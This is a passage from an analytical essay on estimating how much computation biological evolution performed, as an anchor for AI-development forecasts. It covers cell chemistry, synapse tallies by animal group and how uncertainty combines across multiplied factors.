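Copying a DNA letter involves only two bits, while a FLOP combines two numbers of perhaps 32 or 64 bits each. A computer can copy a billion letters within its memory without any floating-point arithmetic. If only the sequence matters, these copying steps take close to zero FLOP.

Simulating the chemistry takes an enormous amount of arithmetic. Chemists typically simulate moving atoms in steps of about two femtoseconds (a femtosecond is 10^-15 seconds). A bacterial ribosome and the water around it contain about 2 million atoms, and adding one amino acid takes about a twentieth of a second. At 100 FLOP per atom per step, that comes to:

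2 × 10^6 atoms × 2.5 × 10^13 steps × 100 FLOP = 5 × 10^21 FLOP.

The 2 × 10^47 amino acids in the table could therefore correspond to almost no FLOP or to about 10^69 FLOP. The choice of cell model can change the result by more than twenty orders of magnitude, compared with about ten for the choice of neuron model in the neural tally.

Counting each amino acid added to a protein as one FLOP seems a poor way to measure the work involved in producing intelligence, because it attributes far more computation to a person's muscles, gut and skin than to their thoughts. A soil nematode uses about three billionths of a watt. If a fifth of this goes into making proteins, the worm joins about 2 × 10^9 amino acids per second, which is 200,000 times the 10^4 FLOP/s that Cotra assigns to its nervous system. She expected the problem only in ancestors with very few neurons, but it also appears in people.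 A person makes roughly 300 grams of protein a day, which requires joining about 2 × 10^19 amino acids per second, or 20,000 times her figure for the brain.

Counting only string copying also leaves out most of what a cell does. Kempes and colleagues exclude the networks that control metabolism, movement and gene activity because nobody knows how to count all their operations. The circuit that controls swimming in *E. coli* is closer to what people usually mean by computation than string copying is, but a count of letters doesn't include it.

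### Simulating every atom

*Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, an essay by the blogger Meandering Moose, argues that neurons deserve no special treatment in an estimate of evolution's computation. Counting neural operations makes sense for an estimate of learning, because each one can help to change the brain during a person's life. Evolution changes DNA, and a neuron affects which DNA survives only by helping the animal to survive and reproduce. The same is true of the heart, the gut and the outside world, so the author concludes that an upper bound has to include all of them, down to the level of molecules.

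The calculation starts with 10^28 atoms in a person and 10^10 people. It multiplies by a million to allow for other life and the environment, and assigns one operation per second to each atom:

10^28 × 10^10 × 10^6 = 10^44 atoms

10^44 atoms × 1 FLOP/s × 10^16 seconds = 10^60 FLOP.

The essay gives 10^40 atoms and a total of 10^70, but neither figure follows from its inputs. The corrected total is 10^60. Ahuja and Schmidt list that same number as the critic's figure for simulating the whole Earth, so they may have used a corrected version.

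Unlike a neural tally, this calculation includes some of the animals' surroundings. The 10^44 atoms it covers weigh about 7 × 10^17 kilograms. That is roughly 350 times as much as all living things, but about a seventh as much as the atmosphere and much less than the oceans.

The author acknowledges that one operation per atom per second is far too low for a real simulation. With the time steps and arithmetic used above for the ribosome, each atom would need 5 × 10^16 FLOP/s, and the total would be 5 × 10^76. A program could avoid much of this computation, for example by not recalculating the inside of a rock that hardly changes. But a program that can skip the inside of a rock might also be able to skip the inside of a liver.

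### What an engineer could skip

The usual reply is that an engineer doesn't need to reinvent metabolism. A simulated animal gets its energy from the computer, so it has no need to digest food, repair its proteins or fight infections.

This is a good answer to Meandering Moose's argument as far as the computation an engineer would need is concerned. Natural selection acted on the whole animal, but an engineer can choose what to test. If a worm with an excellent nervous system dies because of a faulty gut, its death makes selection for better nervous systems less reliable. Leaving out the gut saves computation and probably improves the search. The author also sees little reason to expect AI to need anything close to the essay's upper bound, because human brains already show that general intelligence is possible.

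Much of the computation inside cells was not part of evolution's search. The smallest bacteria use most of their translation to replace damaged proteins. Landenmark and colleagues count every copy of a genome separately, even in identical clones, because each copy interacts with its own surroundings. That makes sense for measuring the activity of the biosphere, but testing the same design many times adds little to a search.

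Baum's point about reusable genetic parts is harder to answer. If he is right, the organisation of the genome was an important step towards intelligence. Some of the genes that control where cells grow and what they become are older than neurons. An engineer who starts with a few dozen randomly connected nerve cells, and changes their connections one at a time, would not have these parts to reuse.

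Cotra's genome hypothesis gives some idea of how hard it would be to replace the genome's way of building a brain. The hypothesis assumes a model with 750 million parameters, each of which would have to control millions of operations at every step, compared with 1 to 100 in an ordinary neural network. Cotra doubted that researchers could design such a model quickly. They would need to understand how the genome directs brain development, or invent something equally effective, and she saw very little evidence that existing training methods could search such a compact space.

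But researchers may not need a compact genome. Ordinary neural networks have far more parameters, and training can adjust all of them without any knowledge of how a brain develops. Programmers can reuse parts too, since a line of code can repeat a structure a hundred times. Baum's argument shows that the starting point matters, but not that reaching a good one requires repeating 3 billion years of microbial evolution.

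Even if someone had to repeat it, they could probably use far fewer microbes. Running the swimming model for one cell for a day takes about 10^7 FLOP. Doing this for every cell that has ever lived would take 10^46 to 10^47 FLOP, far more than the neural tally. But a population of 10^8 cells, dividing once a day for 3 billion years, adds up to only about 10^20 cells and 10^27 FLOP. Testing how a genome is organised would need a much more detailed model, but even one that took a trillion times as much computation would bring the total to only 10^39 FLOP. However, such a small population might not find the rare innovations that early life depended on.

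### Which conclusions change

Counting life before neurons and computation inside cells most affects the claim that evolution performed 10^41 FLOP, because that estimate covers only nervous systems. A comparable total for all life would require deciding which processes count and how closely a program must reproduce them. If the total includes microbes, the date of the first neurons and the number of worms hardly affect it.

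Among the narrower counts, including single-celled ancestors could matter much more for the ancestral population than for a single line of descent. Following one ancestor at a time through 3 billion years of single cells, at 100 FLOP/s, adds only 10^19 FLOP to a single-line total of 2 × 10^29. But if our single-celled ancestors had a standing population of 10^18, less than a trillionth of the number of prokaryotes alive today, they would add 10^37 FLOP, more than the top of the range for all our ancestors with neurons.

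The 10^41 FLOP figure works as an upper bound on the computation needed to develop AI only if an engineer starts with artificial neurons and a reasonably good way of arranging them. An upper bound that also covered starting with simulated chemistry and waiting for neurons to appear would be 10^60 FLOP or more, which is too high to be useful for predicting when anyone might develop AI.

Cotra's decision to let her omissions offset the computation that better engineering could save also looks less reasonable. If cell chemistry is irrelevant, she has omitted almost nothing and has no reason to ignore those savings. If each amino acid counts as a FLOP, she has omitted about two million times as much computation as she counted.

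## Combining the factors: a rebuilt tally and its uncertainty

If the tally counts only nervous systems, there is now enough evidence to replace Cotra's average worm with a list of animals. The list should include the arthropods she left out, because many of them have far more synapses than a nematode.

### Adding insects

Cotra's 10^4 FLOP/s for a worm with 7,500 synapses is about 1.3 FLOP/s per synapse. A fruit fly's brain has about 5 × 10^7 synapses. If all 10^19 "insects" in the 1952 estimate had brains like this, then at Cotra's rate they would perform:

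10^19 insects × 5 × 10^7 synapses × 1.3 FLOP/s ≈ 7 × 10^26 FLOP/s.

That is about 70 times the figure for her nematodes and would raise her total to 7 × 10^42 FLOP. But a fruit fly weighs about a milligram, so 10^19 of them would weigh ten billion tonnes, about three-quarters as much as all living animals.

The problem arises because more than 95% of the animals in the field counts are mites and springtails. If each has 6 × 10^5 synapses, 10^19 of them would perform 8 × 10^24 FLOP/s, slightly less than Cotra's nematodes. The total rises to 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP/s if 1% have a fly's brain instead, and to 4 × 10^25 if 5% do. Adding arthropods therefore makes Cotra's rate roughly two to five times higher, not 70 times. The result depends heavily on the few with large brains, because 1% of the animals can perform nearly as much computation as the other 99%.

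### A tally by animal group

The table below counts each synapse as one FLOP per second. Its populations and synapse counts come mostly from the sections on field counts and wiring diagrams. The fifth column gives how many years at today's population would produce the same total computation as the group's actual history. For nematodes this is 450 million years, because their average population over 600 million years was probably about three-quarters of today's.

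| Group | Alive now | Range | Synapses in each | Years at today's numbers | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nematodes | 8 × 10^20 | 5 × 10^20 to 3 × 10^21 | 7,500 | 450 million | 9 × 10^40 |
| Mites and springtails | 10^19 | 5 × 10^18 to 2 × 10^19 | 6 × 10^5 | 400 million | 8 × 10^40 |
| Larger insects | 10^17 | 3 × 10^16 to 7 × 10^17 | 10^8 | 300 million | 9 × 10^40 |
| Copepods | 10^19 | 10^18 to 2 × 10^19 | 10^5 | 300 million | 9 × 10^39 |
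| Krill | 10^15 | | 6 × 10^8 | 300 million | 6 × 10^39 |
| Fish | 10^15 | 2 × 10^14 to 3 × 10^16 | 3 × 10^9 | 360 million | 3 × 10^40 |
| Wild mammals | 3 × 10^11 | 10^11 to 10^12 | 1.5 × 10^12 | 66 million | 10^39 |
| All | | | | | 3 × 10^41 |

The figure for larger insects is based on the combined number of ants and above-ground arthropods, each assumed to have a fruit fly's nervous system. The copepod's synapse count is a guess between those of a worm and a springtail. The time periods used for larger insects, copepods and krill are also guesses.

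The result is three times Cotra's total, and half of that difference comes from her rounding the time period down. At today's populations, these animals together perform about 3 × 10^25 FLOP/s, the same as the estimate from the food supply. The agreement is encouraging, but it isn't evidence that a synapse needs roughly one operation per second, because both estimates assume this.

Most of the animals missing from the table would add little. Reducing Suffering lists about 10^19 gastrotrichs, which are tiny aquatic animals, and possibly as many rotifers. If their nervous systems are worm-sized, each group would raise the present rate by about 0.3%. Earthworms could raise it by more than a third, if they number 10^17, the top of the site's range of 10^14 to 10^17, and each has as many synapses as a fly.

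The figure for mites may be too high. Reducing Suffering cites Matthew Colloff's book *Dust Mites*, which gives the brain of an adult female dust mite a diameter of 30 to 40 micrometres. Fitting 5,800 neurons into a sphere of that size would leave only about 4 cubic micrometres per neuron, including its wiring. The smallest mites therefore probably have fewer neurons than the table lists. Even if all mites and springtails had a tenth as many synapses, the total would fall by less than a quarter.

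### The same animals with other neuron models

More detailed models raise the total and change which animals contribute most to it. This table uses the spiking and detailed models from the section on wiring diagrams, with 2,000 neurons for a copepod and a million for a krill.

| Group | Synapse count (FLOP) | Spiking model (FLOP) | Detailed model (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nematodes | 9 × 10^40 | 1.2 × 10^44 | 3 × 10^46 |
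| Mites and springtails | 8 × 10^40 | 10^43 | 10^46 |
| Larger insects | 9 × 10^40 | 5 × 10^42 | 10^46 |
| Copepods and krill | 2 × 10^40 | 3 × 10^42 | 3 × 10^45 |
| Fish | 3 × 10^40 | 2 × 10^42 | 4 × 10^45 |
| Wild mammals | 10^39 | 5 × 10^40 | 10^44 |
| All | 3 × 10^41 | 1.4 × 10^44 | 5 × 10^46 |

In the synapse count, nematodes, tiny arthropods and larger insects contribute about equally. In the spiking model, nematodes contribute about 85%, because the model updates each of their graded synapses a thousand times a second. Updating them a hundred times a second instead would cut their share to about a third and the total to 3 × 10^43 FLOP. Cotra's decision to count only worms is therefore reasonable under the spiking model but leaves out most of the computation under the synapse count.

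### How errors combine when factors multiply

The base-10 logarithm of a power of ten is its exponent. Multiplying numbers adds their logarithms, so a tenfold error in any factor changes the logarithm of the product by 1.

We measure each factor's uncertainty by its standard deviation on the same logarithmic scale, which we call its "spread". If the errors are lognormal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve, the true value has about a two-thirds chance of being within one spread of the median and a 95% chance of being within two.

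The spread of a product is smaller than the sum of the separate spreads, because independent errors sometimes cancel. Suppose two factors are each equally likely to be ten times too high or ten times too low. Each logarithm is off by +1 or −1, so the combined error is equally likely to be +2, 0, 0 or −2. The average of the squared errors is 2, and its square root is about 1.4. In general, the squares add:

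total spread = √(a² + b² + c²).

For Cotra's formula, reasonable spreads are 0.15 for the length of time, 0.7 for the average population and 1.5 for the FLOP/s of one animal. The first is close to the difference between the younger and older dates for the origin of neurons. The other two are rougher judgements.

√(0.15² + 0.7² + 1.5²) = √(0.02 + 0.49 + 2.25) ≈ 1.66

One spread is therefore a factor of about 46 in either direction. Uncertainty about one animal's computation accounts for 81% of the sum of squares, and uncertainty about the date accounts for less than 1%. Knowing exactly when neurons first appeared would leave the total spread at 1.66 orders of magnitude, to two decimal places. A perfect count of every animal that ever lived would reduce it only to 1.51, but halving the uncertainty about one animal's computation would reduce it to 1.04. Studying how much computation a worm's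 neurons perform is therefore a better way to improve the estimate than refining the animal count.

Adding the squares of the factors' spreads gives a total range of 6.6 orders of magnitude, counting two spreads on each side. A common mistake is to multiply all the lowest values together and then all the highest, which gives 9.4. The true total could be at the top of that wider range only if all three factors were at their highest values together. Each has about a 2% chance of being that high or higher, so if they are independent, the chance for all three is less than one in 80,000. The error grows with the number of factors, and with nine equally uncertain factors the range is three times too wide on the logarithmic scale.

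### The median and the mean

A lognormal distribution also has a mean far above its median. If s is the spread,

mean ÷ median = e^((s × ln 10)² / 2).

For a spread of 1.66, the mean is about 1,500 times the median, so a median of 10^41 FLOP implies a mean of 1.5 × 10^44. Both are correct averages of the same distribution, but the true total has only about a 3% chance of being as high as the mean.

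The mean is so high because half of it comes from outcomes with a combined probability of about one in 15,000, in which the total is more than two million times the median. Nobody has evidence about the shape of the distribution that far above the median, so the median is a much safer summary. For an upper limit, a high percentile makes more sense than the mean. The 95th percentile here is about 540 times the median, or 5 × 10^43 FLOP.

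### An example from the search for alien life

The same problem arises with the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors to estimate the number of detectable civilisations in our galaxy. Most people who use it choose one value for each factor. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argue in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* that this treats every factor as certain and makes the apparent absence of aliens seem far more surprising than it is.

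Their simplest example has nine factors, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.2. Multiplying the nine middle values of 0.1 gives each star a one-in-a-billion chance of producing a civilisation. In a galaxy of 100 billion stars we would then expect 100 civilisations, and the chance of finding none would be 3.7 × 10^-44.

Sandberg and colleagues then used Monte Carlo simulation, which picks a random value for each factor, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times. The galaxy had no civilisations in 21% of runs. The average number was still 100, because the average of a product of independent factors is the product of their averages. Using single values had given the right average but a badly wrong probability of an empty galaxy.

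The more realistic model in "Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" gives a mean of 27 million civilisations and a median of 0.32. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from how often life begins, for which the model uses a spread of 50 orders of magnitude. Even with the most optimistic published value for every other factor, there is a 41% chance that the expected number of civilisations is below one.

One factor also accounts for most of the uncertainty in the neural tally, which limits how far we can trust the lognormal formulas above. A product of many independent factors tends towards a lognormal distribution, but Sandberg and colleagues found that seven factors were too few for this when one of them was very uncertain and had an unusually shaped distribution. In the neural tally, the shape of the total's distribution depends mostly on the distribution assumed for one animal's computation.

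They also tried to measure uncertainty by how much published estimates disagree, drawing a value for each factor at random from different papers and multiplying the values. This would work poorly for the neural tally because there are only a few estimates, and some share a source. Ray, for example, uses the same source for insects as Shulman and Bostrom. Agreement between such estimates would make the uncertainty look smaller than it is.

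### Adding groups instead of multiplying factors

The synapse count is a sum over animal groups, so an error in one group's estimate changes only that group's share, whereas an error in one factor of a product changes the whole answer. Twice as many nematodes would raise the count by less than 30%. Ten times as many fish would double it, but a tenth as many would lower it by only about a tenth. Underestimating a group by a large factor therefore affects the total more than overestimating it by the same factor.

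To see how this affects the total, we can give each group its own spread. For mites and springtails, we judge the spread to be about 0.2 for present population, 0.2 for history and 0.7 for synapses, which combine to about 0.8. Similar judgements give 0.4 for nematodes, 0.6 for larger insects, 0.9 for fish, and 0.9 for copepods and krill together.

A simple alternative to Monte Carlo simulation is to give each of these five groups a low, a middle and a high value, all equally likely, which produces 3^5, or 243, combinations. If the groups' errors are independent, the median total is about 6 × 10^41 FLOP, and two-thirds of the totals fall between 3 × 10^41 and 9 × 10^41. The median is twice the table's total because a group can exceed its expected value by far more than it can fall below it. Using only three values leaves out the rarest outcomes, so the true range is somewhat wider. But the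 sum is less uncertain than any single group, with a spread of about 0.3.

This result treats one FLOP per synapse per second as certain. If the true figure were ten, every group would rise tenfold, and no number of extra groups would cancel the error. We therefore can't draw a separate random value for each group, as if the error for worms had nothing to do with the error for flies. It is better to estimate the number of synapses first and then multiply by a single uncertain figure for the computation at each one. (The shift isn't perfectly uniform, since the spiking model raises the worms' total more than the others'.)

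Suppose the computation per synapse has a median of 10 FLOP/s and a spread of 1.5 orders of magnitude. That median is between the simplest count and the spiking model, and matches the top of the range implied by 10^15 FLOP/s for a human brain. The total then has a median of 6 × 10^42 FLOP and a spread of √(0.3² + 1.5²), or about 1.53. It has a two-thirds chance of being between 2 × 10^41 and 2 × 10^44 FLOP. Uncertainty about the animals adds almost nothing to the width of this range. Using Cotra's 1.3 FLOP/s per synapse as the median would divide all three figures by about eight.

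Errors in the population estimates aren't fully independent either. All these animals depend on the same food supply, so if nematodes eat more of it, less is left for the others. Several groups are therefore less likely to have very high totals at once. A poor food supply in the distant past, however, would reduce many groups together.

### Cotra's own distribution

Cotra also used a distribution instead of a single number, with a median of about 10^41 FLOP. She included uncertainty about the length of evolutionary time, the average population and the computation in a nematode's nervous system. Her fourth uncertain input, how much better or worse human-designed architectures might be than brains, differs in kind from the other three. Elsewhere in her report, she puts that uncertainty at about three orders of magnitude either way.

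She then multiplied the result by another factor, based on her views about algorithmic progress. It has a median of about 1, a spread of about five orders of magnitude, and a long tail of low values. The factor reflects her view that researchers could train a transformative model with as much computation as evolution performed, and that there is a substantial chance they could do it with much less.

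The last two inputs make Cotra's curve an estimate of the computation training would require, not the computation nervous systems performed. They also account for most of the curve's width. With spreads of 1.66 for the biological factors, 1.5 for the architectures and 5 for the last factor, the total spread is about 5.5. Removing all the biological uncertainty would reduce it only to 5.2. The biological figure comes from the example above, not from Cotra, but any similar value would lead to the same conclusion.

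The two engineering factors may also overlap. A better architecture and a better training algorithm can both reduce the computation needed, and it isn't obvious how to separate their effects. Cotra centres the architecture adjustment one order of magnitude above the brain when she estimates how large a transformative model would be. Applying that adjustment in full here would raise the median towards 10^42, although the skewed factor would partly offset the increase. She doesn't explain how the two combine to leave the median near 10^41.

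For the lifetime anchor, she used a mirror image of the skewed factor, with the same spread but a median of 1,000 and a long tail on the high side. She thought a single lifetime was probably too little computation and all of evolution probably more than enough, so both long tails extend towards the range between them.

The evolution distribution's left tail includes amounts of computation that companies could already afford in 2020. Cotra cut off all her distributions at the 10^23 FLOP used to train AlphaStar and lowered the probabilities between 10^23 and 10^27 FLOP. She reasoned that companies would probably already have built transformative AI if so little computation were enough. This removed less than 5% of the evolution distribution, compared with about 30% of the lifetime distribution.

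### Facts and definitions

Epoch AI's visual summary of Cotra's report lists three uncertainties in the evolution anchor: how to count evolutionary computation and compare it with operations on a computer chip, how much computation species perform on average, and how human-designed architectures compare with a random search. Only the second is mainly a question about animals, and its answer depends on which species are included.

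Some of the uncertainty in the tally is about facts, and some is about definitions. A complete record of every animal that ever lived, with every signal in its nervous system, would show how many nematodes there were 400 million years ago and when the first neurons appeared. But two people could both accept that record and still disagree about whether to count beetles. More evidence can reduce the factual uncertainty, but people who disagree about definitions need to say which question they are asking.

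Averaging estimates that use different definitions gives a number that doesn't estimate any of the defined quantities. A count limited to ancestral populations comes to about 10^36 FLOP, while Cotra's count of all animals gives 10^41. Their geometric mean, about 3 × 10^38, estimates neither. The arithmetic mean is even worse, because the largest figure dominates it. Ahuja and Schmidt list 10^60 FLOP, for simulating the whole Earth's molecules, as an "updated evolution anchor" beside Cotra's 10^41. Giving that figure a 1% weight would make the mean 10^58, regardless of how accurately neural computation had been counted.

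Sempere thinks that leaving out the animals' surroundings could be an error of many orders of magnitude. But widening the range around 10^41 to cover it would be confusing, because that would mix the computation needed to simulate a world with uncertainty about the neurons. A separate estimate for the surroundings, with its own range, is clearer.

The number of FLOP per synapse is harder to classify. Whether a simple model can reproduce a worm's behaviour is a factual question that a successful simulation could answer. But the purpose of the simulation determines whether reproducing behaviour is enough or the model must also copy the flow of ions in each neuron. Carlsmith's median for a human brain, on the website of Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), also applies to one particular type of model.

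The range from 2 × 10^41 to 2 × 10^44 FLOP therefore applies only to models that reproduce behaviour. The starting point for simulating every ion current is the detailed model's 5 × 10^46 FLOP. Combining the two into one distribution would overstate biologists' uncertainty about nervous systems, because much of the spread would come from differences in what people want to simulate.
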